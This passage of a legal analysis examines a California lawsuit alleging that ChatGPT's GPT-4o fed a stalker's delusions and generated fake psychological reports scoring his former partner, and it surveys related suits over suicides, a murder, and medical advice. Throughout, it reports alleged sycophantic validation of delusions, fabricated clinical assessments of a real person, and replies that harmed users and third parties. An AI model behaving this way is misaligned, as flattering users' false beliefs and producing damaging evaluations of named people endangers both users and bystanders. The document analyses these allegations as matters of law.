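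The user's own crimes do not automatically excuse OpenAI. If the risk of his misconduct was the reason the company should have been careful, his misconduct cannot relieve it of responsibility. Otherwise, a woman who gave her car keys to a drunk driver could always blame the driver. But OpenAI can be responsible only for the kinds of crime it should have foreseen. A weapons flag makes bomb threats easier to foresee, but Doe does not allege that those threats targeted her. Her November report made further harassment foreseeable, and arguably threats as well, because stalkers often become more threatening over time.

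The Florida plaintiffs must also prove causation. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, alleges that unsafe conditions in ChatGPT were "a substantial factor in causing the harm", according to CyberScoop. Mall alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT how to load and operate the shotgun shortly before the attack. The shotgun failed to fire and he used the Glock instead, so that advice did not cause any of the gunshot wounds. The answer about lunchtime crowds is a more plausible cause, because he attacked within the hours ChatGPT had given him.

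### Distress without a physical injury

Mall has physical injuries, but Doe is mainly claiming for distress. California once required a physical injury to recover for negligently caused distress, but its Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). A doctor had wrongly diagnosed a woman with syphilis and told her to inform her husband, and the marriage broke down amid suspicion of infidelity. The court let the husband sue for serious emotional distress alone.

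*Potter v. Firestone Tire and Rubber* (1993) set limits on such claims. The plaintiffs lived near a landfill where Firestone had dumped toxic waste, and they feared that their contaminated water would give them cancer. The California Supreme Court explained that people have no general duty to avoid carelessly causing distress. The defendant must normally have breached some other duty and, with rare exceptions, that breach must have threatened physical injury, not just property or financial interests.

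Doe can argue that giving a dangerous stalker access to ChatGPT threatened her physical safety. The weapons flag supports her because it was a warning of violence, even though it was not about her. If a jury believes that ChatGPT made the user more dangerous, the terror she felt after his threats should qualify.

Recovering for the psychological reports is harder because, although they humiliated her and may have cost her business, a false score does not in itself threaten physical injury. The usual claim for a damaged reputation is defamation, which is not one of her six claims. OpenAI's connection with the reports may be easier to prove than its connection with the threats, but she may find it easier to recover for the distress the threats caused.

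## Product liability and the claim of unlicensed psychology

Doe's third and fourth claims rest on strict product liability, which does not require her to prove that OpenAI was careless. The California Supreme Court established this rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit William Greenman in the forehead. The court held that a manufacturer is liable if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. It wanted manufacturers to pay for these injuries because the people injured could do little to protect themselves.

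A strict liability claim would let Doe avoid the dispute over what OpenAI knew about her former partner. She could win even if the weapons flag was a false alarm and nobody in Trust and Safety read her email. She could also claim for the harassment before August 2025, as long as a defect in GPT-4o contributed to it. But she first has to show that strict liability covers ChatGPT.

### Product or service?

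Under strict liability, someone hurt by a defective product, such as a pair of scissors, can sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The rule doesn't cover services, so someone hurt by a hairdresser has to prove carelessness. ChatGPT resembles a product because OpenAI offers the same software to millions of people, but it also resembles a service because OpenAI runs it on its own computers and generates a new answer for each person. In the coordinated California cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

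Courts are reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court, applying California law, refused to hold the publisher strictly liable for the ideas in the book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It also suggested that faulty software might be a product.

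The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. The company argued that its app was a service, but Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, held that it was a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expression within it. Her examples of design included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms.

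Doe's claims are harder to divide in this way. Sycophancy shows only in a chatbot's replies, whereas age checks are separate from anything it writes. OpenAI can argue that Doe objects to sentences about helicopters and integrity scores. She can answer that she objects to the training that made such sentences likely, whatever the subject. Conway did count human mannerisms as design, even though they also appear in the text. Doe's complaints about ChatGPT's memory and its failure to end dangerous conversations fit the ruling more easily.

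*Garcia* has limited authority in San Francisco, because Conway was a federal trial judge applying Florida law. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope", though he also thought such lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

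California judges have disagreed about apps:

- In *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a pharmacy gave Kathleen Hardin a drug leaflet that left out a warning about the reaction she suffered. PDX had changed its software so that the pharmacy could print a shortened leaflet. An appeals court let her strict-liability claim continue because she was treating the software as the product, not the information it printed.
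- In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a trial judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product".
- In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a tentative ruling, another trial judge thought it enough at the start of a case for the plaintiffs to allege that the Uber app was a product. They would have to prove it later.

*Hardin* is the most useful of these to Doe because it comes from an appeals court and distinguishes a program from its text. *Argast* suggests that she might survive a demurrer just by alleging, as she does, that ChatGPT is a product. But Carolyn Kuhl, the judge handling California's coordinated suits over social media addiction, rejected the product-liability claims in those suits at the same stage in 2023.

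The later chatbot cases have not settled the question. In March 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, called it unclear whether courts would extend strict liability to language models. The next month, a federal judge let a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, proceed alongside a state case. The federal suit includes strict-liability claims, but the judge decided only not to pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

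National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that OpenAI's "service" argument will be "dispositive" if a court accepts it. In Doe's case, it would defeat two of her six claims. Kuhl let the social media plaintiffs proceed with their negligence claims, and in March 2026 a jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube. The lawyer Robert Tauler told Daily Journal that Doe's complaint seemed to be "cribbing" from that litigation. If so, the precedent is better for her negligence claim than for her product claims.

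### Two ways to prove a bad design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a loader began to tip on sloping ground, and falling lumber hit Ray Barker as he tried to escape. The California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

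The consumer test works best when jurors can rely on everyday experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court gave the example of a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, which a driver knows should not happen without needing an engineer to explain it. For more technical questions, such as how a car's frame should behave in a specific collision, the court required the risk-benefit test.

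OpenAI will probably argue that how a language model is trained is too technical for the consumer expectations test. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and a juror need not understand reinforcement learning to have an opinion about a chatbot that tells a frightened man he is under surveillance. Doe alleges that ordinary consumers would not expect a "helpful and safe tool" to reinforce delusions. That seems right for someone in his condition, although by 2025 many users knew that chatbots flattered people and made mistakes.

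The reports on Doe fit the consumer expectations test less well. A man who gives a chatbot his former girlfriend's emails and asks for a psychological profile probably expects to get one, even though the profile endangers her. Doe's lawyers would do better to use the risk-benefit test for this part of the case, because it considers harm to other people and does not depend on what the user expected.

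National Law Review doubts that design-defect law suits language models, because developers cannot trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. But Doe does not need to find a faulty line of code, because she could compare GPT-4o with a version that OpenAI had trained differently and show that GPT-4o encouraged delusions more often. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it linked a rise in flattery to changes in training.

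### The safer designs Doe proposes

Under the risk-benefit test, a jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product's usefulness. *Barker* puts the burden of proof on OpenAI once Doe has shown causation, which helps her considerably because the company holds most of the evidence. Edelson PC suggests several safer designs, some much better than others.

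OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT to reject false premises. ChatGPT would first have had to detect them, and rejecting every one would hamper novelists, as well as students who ask what might have happened if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. A better design would correct the user and still help with the request. ChatGPT could have told this man that his readings did not show a cure, while still helping him write to a sleep clinic.

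OpenAI's later tests suggest that such a design was feasible, since an updated GPT-5 did much better than the original in difficult mental health conversations. California courts normally exclude evidence of later safety improvements when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from making improvements. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict-liability cases. Doe could therefore use the newer model as evidence against the older one more freely in her strict-liability claims than in her negligence claims. OpenAI could still argue that it did not yet know how to make the improvement when it released GPT-4o in 2024.

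ChatGPT could also have ended the conversation. Edelson PC points out that OpenAI already used hard stops for copyrighted and restricted material. But delusions are harder to detect than song lyrics, because a program can check a request for lyrics against the lyrics themselves and has no similar list of delusions. Ending a chat can also leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, and this user could have started a new one.

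A limit on the length of conversations would be easier to build, since a program only has to count messages. In February 2023 Microsoft restricted its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to five questions per conversation because long sessions could confuse it. Users disliked the restriction, and Microsoft soon relaxed it. A crude remedy for OpenAI's problem with long conversations was therefore known more than a year before GPT-4o came out. A five-question limit would ruin ChatGPT for a programmer or a student, but a compulsory break after many hours of talk about persecution would not inconvenience most users.

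Edelson PC's third suggestion, that ChatGPT should decline to characterise real people whom the user names, would have affected the reports most directly. Applied literally, it would also stop a historian from asking about Napoleon and a manager from drafting a performance review, and the user could have evaded it by leaving out Doe's name and adding it afterwards. A narrower rule would forbid ChatGPT to diagnose a private person or score her character, whether or not the user names her. Users would probably lose little if ChatGPT refused to give a former girlfriend 26 per cent for integrity, and a woman worried about her partner could still describe what he did and ask whether it was dangerous.

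The narrower rule is therefore Doe's best design argument, at least about the reports. For her claims about her former partner's delusions, she would need to rely on the first design and offer evidence that a franker chatbot would have changed his mind or at least not encouraged him.

### A person who never used the product

The plaintiff in a product case is usually the buyer or user, but Doe can sue as a bystander under *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). In that case, part of a Rambler's drive shaft allegedly came loose, and the car crossed the road and hit another vehicle, causing injuries and a death. The California Supreme Court let the people from the other vehicle rely on strict liability. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because bystanders have no chance to inspect the car or choose a different one.

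Doe had no say in her former partner's choice of chatbot and could not change its settings. Harm to people like her was also foreseeable, since users constantly discuss their partners and relatives with ChatGPT. In a similar Florida case, which Conway relied on in *Garcia*, a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product.

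Doe's case differs from *Elmore* in two ways that weaken her claim. First, her former partner chose to send the reports and make the threats, whereas the Rambler's driver did not intend to hit anyone. Strict liability extends to foreseeable misuse, but the more deliberate the misuse, the harder it is to blame the design. Second, the victims in *Elmore* suffered physical harm. California courts have sometimes allowed strict-liability claims for distress, but typically when the plaintiff saw someone whom a defective product had physically injured or killed. Doe would be seeking damages for distress, lost business and a damaged reputation, although no one was physically injured.

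### What a warning could have done

Doe's fourth claim is that ChatGPT was defective because it lacked adequate warnings. Under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), a manufacturer can be strictly liable for failing to warn about a risk that it knew about or could have discovered using the best science of the time. OpenAI's public statements prove that it knew about sycophancy by the end of April 2025. The harder issue is whether a warning would have prevented any of the harm.

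A warning would have had to reach the user before he began dismissing everyone who doubted him. Even then, its effect might not have lasted. In a later suit against OpenAI, former pastor Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers "faded" as he kept using it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. If that also happened here, a notice on the first day would have done little for such a heavy user.

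Doe's own emails contain a better example of how a warning could have helped. In July 2025 she suggested that her former partner have ChatGPT assess one of his emails. She would have been less likely to do so if she had known that the chatbot tended to agree with its user. OpenAI had discussed the problem in blog posts by then, but few people read company blogs.

This example helps her only a little. By his account, he had already adapted an earlier copy of her prompt, so she would have needed the warning sooner. He might also have thought of the reports without her. When a product is dangerous mainly because of users who will ignore warnings, the sensible remedy is to change the product, so the design claim fits her facts better.

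### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

Doe's sixth claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Conduct that fits any one of the three descriptions breaks the law, and Doe alleges all three. A private plaintiff cannot win damages under this law, but the court can order the business to return her money or change its practices.

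The term "unlawful" lets a plaintiff base a claim on a breach of another law, even one that normally only the state can enforce. Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC, first cite negligence, negligent entrustment and strict liability. But these rules were mostly made by judges, and courts have often required a breach of a statute or regulation. Doe therefore relies heavily on her second argument, that ChatGPT violated the statute against practising psychology without a licence.

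She argues that designing ChatGPT around engagement is "unfair" because the design's harm outweighs its usefulness. Some California courts apply this balancing test, which would let her reuse much of her design-defect argument without having to show that ChatGPT is a product. Others require that the conduct go against a specific policy found in legislation, and there the licensing statute would again be her best support.

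The "fraudulent" part of the claim is the weakest. Doe alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, reliable and neutral while concealing its tendency to validate users. Under *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), a private plaintiff suing over a misleading statement must show that she relied on it. Doe did not buy ChatGPT. Her July suggestion shows some trust in the chatbot, but she does not connect that suggestion to anything OpenAI told the public or to any money she lost.

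For any part of the claim to succeed, Doe must show that she "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice, a requirement that voters imposed on private plaintiffs in 2004 through Proposition 64. Fear and humiliation do not count, however severe. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court accepted that people who had bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." met the requirement, because they would not otherwise have spent the money.

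Doe alleges continuing damage to her business and economic opportunities. Lost income could be enough, but she will need to identify it and connect it to OpenAI's conduct. A client who left after receiving a ChatGPT report would be much better evidence than a general decline in sales. She might also use expenses that the harassment forced her to pay, such as a new lock or a hotel room when she was afraid to go home. Even a small loss is enough, so receipts for a few such expenses could fill this gap in her claim.

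### ChatGPT as an unlicensed psychologist

California forbids practising psychology without a licence. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI broke section 2903 of the Business and Professions Code twice, by acting as the user's therapist and by evaluating Doe.

The first argument relies on a statutory phrase about using psychological methods to "modify feelings, conditions, attitudes, and behaviors". The phrase comes from the definition of psychotherapy, which also requires that the methods be part of a "professional relationship", an important condition that Edelson PC leaves out. ChatGPT talked to the user about his fears and rated his sanity, which overlaps with what therapists do. But there is little evidence that he thought he was in therapy, and he was trying to prove that he did not need it. A friend who talked to him every night about the same fears could influence him just as much without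 practising psychology.

The evaluations of Doe fit section 2903 better, because it also covers assessment, diagnosis and the interpretation of tests of personality and emotion. The objection that Doe was never ChatGPT's patient would not be decisive, since psychologists often assess people who are not their patients, such as parents in a custody dispute, and need a licence for that work too. On this theory, the user was the client, and ChatGPT gave him a professional assessment of Doe.

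Nathan Mubasher, a health care lawyer, told Daily Journal that the claim about the reports was "the most legally viable novel theory in this complaint". He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had tested it against an AI company. The newspaper connects his remark with the false credentials and citations in the reports and does not mention section 2903, so he may not have been endorsing Edelson PC's reading of the statute.

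OpenAI's most natural defence is that ChatGPT is a writing tool, and that typing a fake diagnosis in Microsoft Word does not make Microsoft a psychologist. The comparison fails because Word does not supply the diagnosis, whereas by Doe's account ChatGPT selected the clinical terms, assigned the scores and drew the conclusions.

In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a company had practised law without a licence under California law through a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. Customers entered their details, and the software decided which property they could protect and filled in the forms. This precedent undermines any argument that only a human being can practise a profession. However, the company had also advertised the software's legal expertise, while OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant.

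If Doe won a broad ruling that any clinical-style analysis of a person's mental state is unlicensed psychology, ChatGPT would have broken the law by doing what she suggested in July. The ruling could also cover replies to people who ask chatbots whether they seem depressed, and a useful reply may persuade someone to see a doctor. A court could avoid these results by limiting the theory to text presented as a professional evaluation, with scores and formal findings about a real person.

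### California's new law and the later suits

In October 2025 California passed AB 489, a law on AI systems that pose as licensed health professionals. It prohibits wording in a system's advertising or functions that implies a licensed human is providing the care, advice, reports or assessments. State licensing boards enforce it. Edelson PC does not cite the law in the complaint, probably for good reason. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after all the reports Doe is known to have received. The reports she submitted to the court are also attributed to an "Analytical AI Framework", which does not suggest a licensed human.

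In AB 489, California's legislators addressed AI in health care by regulating false impressions about licences. Illinois had banned AI therapy outright that August, and OpenAI could argue that California would have done the same if it wanted chatbots to stop discussing psychology. Doe could reply that AB 489 added to the older licensing rules without replacing them, so the meaning of section 2903 has not changed.

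Other plaintiffs have since used the licensing theory, mainly over medical advice. Winters, who sued in July 2026, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him for weeks from seeking help for what turned out to be a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026) reports that he was using GPT-4o, which told him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. A third suit, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), concerns advice to a man about his mental health treatment.

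In all three suits, the person who allegedly received the advice was also the one it harmed. Licensing laws most obviously address that situation. A treatment plan also looks more like professional practice than a hostile report does. If these plaintiffs win, Doe can argue that software can break the licensing laws, but she will still have to extend the principle to someone who never asked for advice.

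Doe might avoid the need to show lost money by basing a negligence claim on section 2903. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is a possible model, since it lists a claim headed "Negligence (Cal. Business Code)" separately from its claim under the Unfair Competition Law. In California, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered. Doe would have to persuade the court that the licensing rules protect the subjects of psychological reports as well as the clients who order them.

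### Why there is no defamation claim

Doe's lawyers call the reports "defamatory" and ask for damages for harm to her reputation, but they do not sue for defamation. To win such a claim, she would have to show that OpenAI communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about her to someone else, and that it was at least negligent in doing so. ChatGPT's messages to the user could count as communication to someone else.

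The best-known American case of this kind is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in Georgia. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon discovered the error and did not publish it. The trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be inaccurate and the journalist had not believed the accusation. Walters, whom the court considered a public figure, also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any harm.

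Doe's facts are better than Walters's in several ways. She is a private person, so she would not have to prove that OpenAI knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Her former partner treated the reports as findings and sent them to her family and clients, and she says they hurt her business. But many of the accusations against Doe probably came from him, whereas the journalist had not invented the accusation against Walters. It is hard to argue that ChatGPT damaged her reputation with him by repeating what he had just told it. He was also the one who sent out the reports, although OpenAI might share responsibility if that was foreseeable.

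Doe's lawyers do not explain why they left out a defamation claim, but including one could weaken their product claims. Under *Garcia*, Doe wants to show that her injuries came from ChatGPT's design and not from the ideas it expressed. A defamation claim would rest entirely on the offending statements, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to call its chatbot a source of speech. Doe would also have to go through the reports sentence by sentence and prove that accusations about her private life are false.

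Doe's case may have to meet the requirements of defamation law even though she does not plead defamation. In *Blatty v. New York Times* (1986), William Peter Blatty, who wrote *The Exorcist*, sued because the newspaper had left his new novel off its bestseller list. He also relied on other legal claims, but the California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's limits on defamation apply to any claim whose real basis is a damaging falsehood. OpenAI could use *Blatty* against the part of Doe's case that concerns her reputation. The ruling would help much less against her claim that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions, since that harm did not depend on anyone else believing the reports.

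## OpenAI's defences and the coordinated California cases

OpenAI has said little publicly about its defence in Doe's case. At the April hearing it objected that cutting off the user might violate his free-speech rights, but no demurrer or answer to her complaint has come to light since. A California defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI has probably either responded without press coverage or obtained more time. Its arguments in other lawsuits are the best guide to what Doe can expect, and many of those suits are now before a single judge in San Francisco.

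### One judge for many cases

California can put one judge in charge of similar civil suits from different counties, so that the parties don't argue over the same documents and legal questions in each court. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike in a class action. The ChatGPT suits are grouped as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431.

In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven new suits asked the courts to coordinate their cases with the one Adam Raine's parents had filed in August. Five of the eight suits concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Survivors brought the other three. One of them, Allan Brooks, a Canadian, says ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Doe's former partner similarly believed he had cured sleep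 apnea.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate the cases on 3 February 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). He included four later suits, bringing the total to 12. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the total at 13, perhaps because it includes a suit that the lawyers had listed but Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

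OpenAI supported coordination. Among the plaintiffs, only Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which acts for the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was murdered, opposed it. Edelson PC represents both. Murphy did not record their reasons, but Edelson had sued first and had an obvious reason to object, since coordination could make its clients wait for everyone else. Murphy did pause all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, and he barred further argument over the complaints in the meantime.

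At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge, Ethan Schulman, that the number of suits could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, and said he would restructure it if its members failed to cooperate (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

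Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026, filed one of the newest cases. Habib told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). He alleges that Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in late March, a month after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If so, a newer model generated those replies, and the coordinated cases are no longer only about GPT-4o. This could help Doe if GPT-5 generated some of the reports about her, although she would have to amend her complaint to use it.

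Schulman has not published a ruling on a demurrer, Section 230, free speech or whether ChatGPT is a product, so neither Doe nor OpenAI can yet cite a decision from the coordinated proceeding on these issues. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court in the Raine case had not resolved duty, defect or causation. No trial date has been reported.

### Whether Doe's case has joined them

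No public document shows that Doe's case is part of the proceeding. She sued two months after Murphy's order, so the order could not have included her case. In a May overview of its AI lawsuits, Edelson PC (2026) described her case without mentioning coordination. The overview didn't mention it for Raine or Adams either, so the omission is only weak evidence that her case is separate.

Either side could ask Schulman to add Doe's case if it shares a question of law or fact with the others. It clearly does, because Doe makes many of the same allegations about the design and testing of GPT-4o. The Adams case also shows that a suit can be included even if the victim didn't use ChatGPT. But no other suit in the group is known to involve a banned account that OpenAI restored, or a victim who wrote to the company for help. These are the strongest parts of Doe's case, and she would gain little by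 waiting while 33 other plaintiffs argue about sycophancy.

Joining would give Doe access to evidence about GPT-4o that she could hardly afford to collect alone. It could also tie her to rulings on complaints that other lawyers wrote. In California's coordinated social media cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on a master complaint containing the plaintiffs' shared allegations, together with three short individual complaints (Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023)). If Schulman does the same and decides that ChatGPT is a service, Doe could lose her two product claims with little chance to argue that her facts are different.

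### What OpenAI has argued elsewhere

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint on 25 November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It relied on Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025). The company listed Section 230 among its defences.

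| Defence | In Doe's case | In other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account may violate the user's speech rights | Raised on 13 April | None reported |
| OpenAI had no duty to warn or protect | None reported | Raised over Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University |
| The user's history or misuse caused the harm | None reported | Raised in Raine |
| ChatGPT is a service | None reported | Raised in the coordinated proceeding |
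| Section 230 | None reported | Listed in Raine |
| The First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies | None reported | Apparently raised in a Florida State University suit |

OpenAI could easily use the argument about a user's history against Doe, because her former partner said his fear for his life began before ChatGPT existed. The misuse argument is less promising. He broke OpenAI's rules on harassment, but Doe never agreed to those rules and told the company he was breaking them. OpenAI would struggle to call the misuse unforeseeable if it knew about it and let it continue.

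### The killing of Suzanne Adams

The coordinated case most like Doe's concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled her in their home in August 2025, then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Altman and 20 unnamed employees and investors that December. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) called it the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

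The estate alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, agreed with Soelberg's paranoid beliefs for months and added to them. It allegedly told him that his mother was watching him and that a printer in the house was a surveillance device. It also agreed that she and a friend had tried to poison him with psychedelic drugs through the vents of his car. It allegedly said that the people watching him were "terrified of what happens if you succeed". ChatGPT reportedly told Doe's former partner something very similar about powerful forces and his sleep apnea cure.

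Soelberg posted several hours of video of himself scrolling through these chats, so the estate could quote many replies directly. The public chats include no discussion of killing his mother or himself. Collins and colleagues report that, by the estate's account, OpenAI refused to hand over the rest. Doe started with much less, but Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers her former partner's chat logs within days. If OpenAI complied, she may now know more about how ChatGPT responded to him than the Adams estate knew about Soelberg's chats when it sued.

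Doe has much better evidence of notice than the estate, because OpenAI had banned her former partner, received his strange emails and acknowledged her report about him. The estate accuses OpenAI of knowing that GPT-4o was dangerous in general, because the company allegedly compressed months of safety testing into a week over its safety team's objections. There is no report that OpenAI had banned Soelberg or that anyone had warned the company about him. The estate says his mother had no idea what ChatGPT was telling him, so she could not have warned OpenAI.

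The estate has the advantage on injury, because a death avoids the California limits on compensation for distress alone.

The two cases are more evenly matched on causation. ChatGPT allegedly gave Soelberg a reason to attack his mother by agreeing that she had tried to poison him, but it is not known to have helped him carry out the killing. In Doe's case, ChatGPT allegedly wrote the documents that humiliated her, a more direct connection than the estate has. But for the voicemails, she has the same difficulty as the estate in connecting ChatGPT's replies to what a man later did. Daily Journal's *Estate sues OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged ChatGPT role in killing* (2025) described liability for violence by third parties as a novel question, and the Adams case could answer it before Doe's does.

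### The suit for the killer's estate

The administrator of Soelberg's own estate, Emily Lyons, also filed a federal suit in San Francisco on 29 December 2025, claiming that ChatGPT drove him to the killing and the suicide. In March, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which sometimes lets a federal court defer to a similar case in state court. OpenAI called the second suit forum shopping and an attempt to recover twice for the same events, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

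Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, the same day Kahn ruled in Doe's case. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, because whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm himself was a different question from whether it encouraged him to harm his mother. He also criticised OpenAI for "repeatedly" misstating the law by treating the doctrine as a command, Daily Journal reported.

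Seeborg decided only where the case could proceed. He did not consider whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protected the company. Law360's list of its reports on the case, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, includes no later ruling.

Part of his reasoning bears on Doe's case. Seeborg noted that whether the company failed to warn depends on which risk it knew about, and that the risk to Adams may have differed from the risk to her son (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). OpenAI could therefore argue that its public statements about deluded or suicidal users do not prove it knew such users endangered other people, and Doe could answer with her November report.

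### Section 230 and who wrote the words

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Facebook is therefore generally not liable for a user's libellous post, although a newspaper can be liable for a libellous letter it prints. Congress wanted websites to be able to host and moderate huge numbers of messages without facing a lawsuit over each one.

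In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out three conditions for this protection. The defendant must run an interactive computer service, the plaintiff's claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had put fake profiles of her on Yahoo with nude photographs, and strangers began contacting her for sex. Yahoo promised to remove the profiles but left them up for weeks. The court held that Section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo was negligent in not removing them, but that she could sue over the broken promise, a type of claim Doe does not make.

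OpenAI would have most trouble with the last condition. Under the law, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it, so a piece of text can have two providers. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied protection to a housing website that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and then used their answers to match them. The court reasoned that the site had materially contributed to the listings' alleged illegality.

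ChatGPT contributes far more than a questionnaire does. The user may have supplied the information that Doe had ignored his messages, but he may never have typed "weaponized concern", and the program apparently worked out the score of 26 per cent. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said it was not meant to cover the output of generative AI. In *Bouck*, a federal trial court also allowed claims against Meta to proceed on the theory that its AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision came at an early stage and does not bind other courts.

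OpenAI could reply that the user was the real author because he chose the emails, made the accusations, asked for the clinical format and may have edited the results. A court might then need the logs to separate his accusations from ChatGPT's additions in each report. Section 230 could protect OpenAI from liability for accusations that ChatGPT merely repeated, but not for diagnoses that it supplied.

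The encoded message is the company's best example. Converting the user's sentence into Base64 added nothing to its meaning, so even if ChatGPT did the conversion, the words were entirely his. His role in circulating the reports is less relevant to Section 230, because protection under the law depends on who created the information. The company can use the fact that he emailed them to Doe's clients to argue about causation.

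### Earlier cases of harassment and dangerous design

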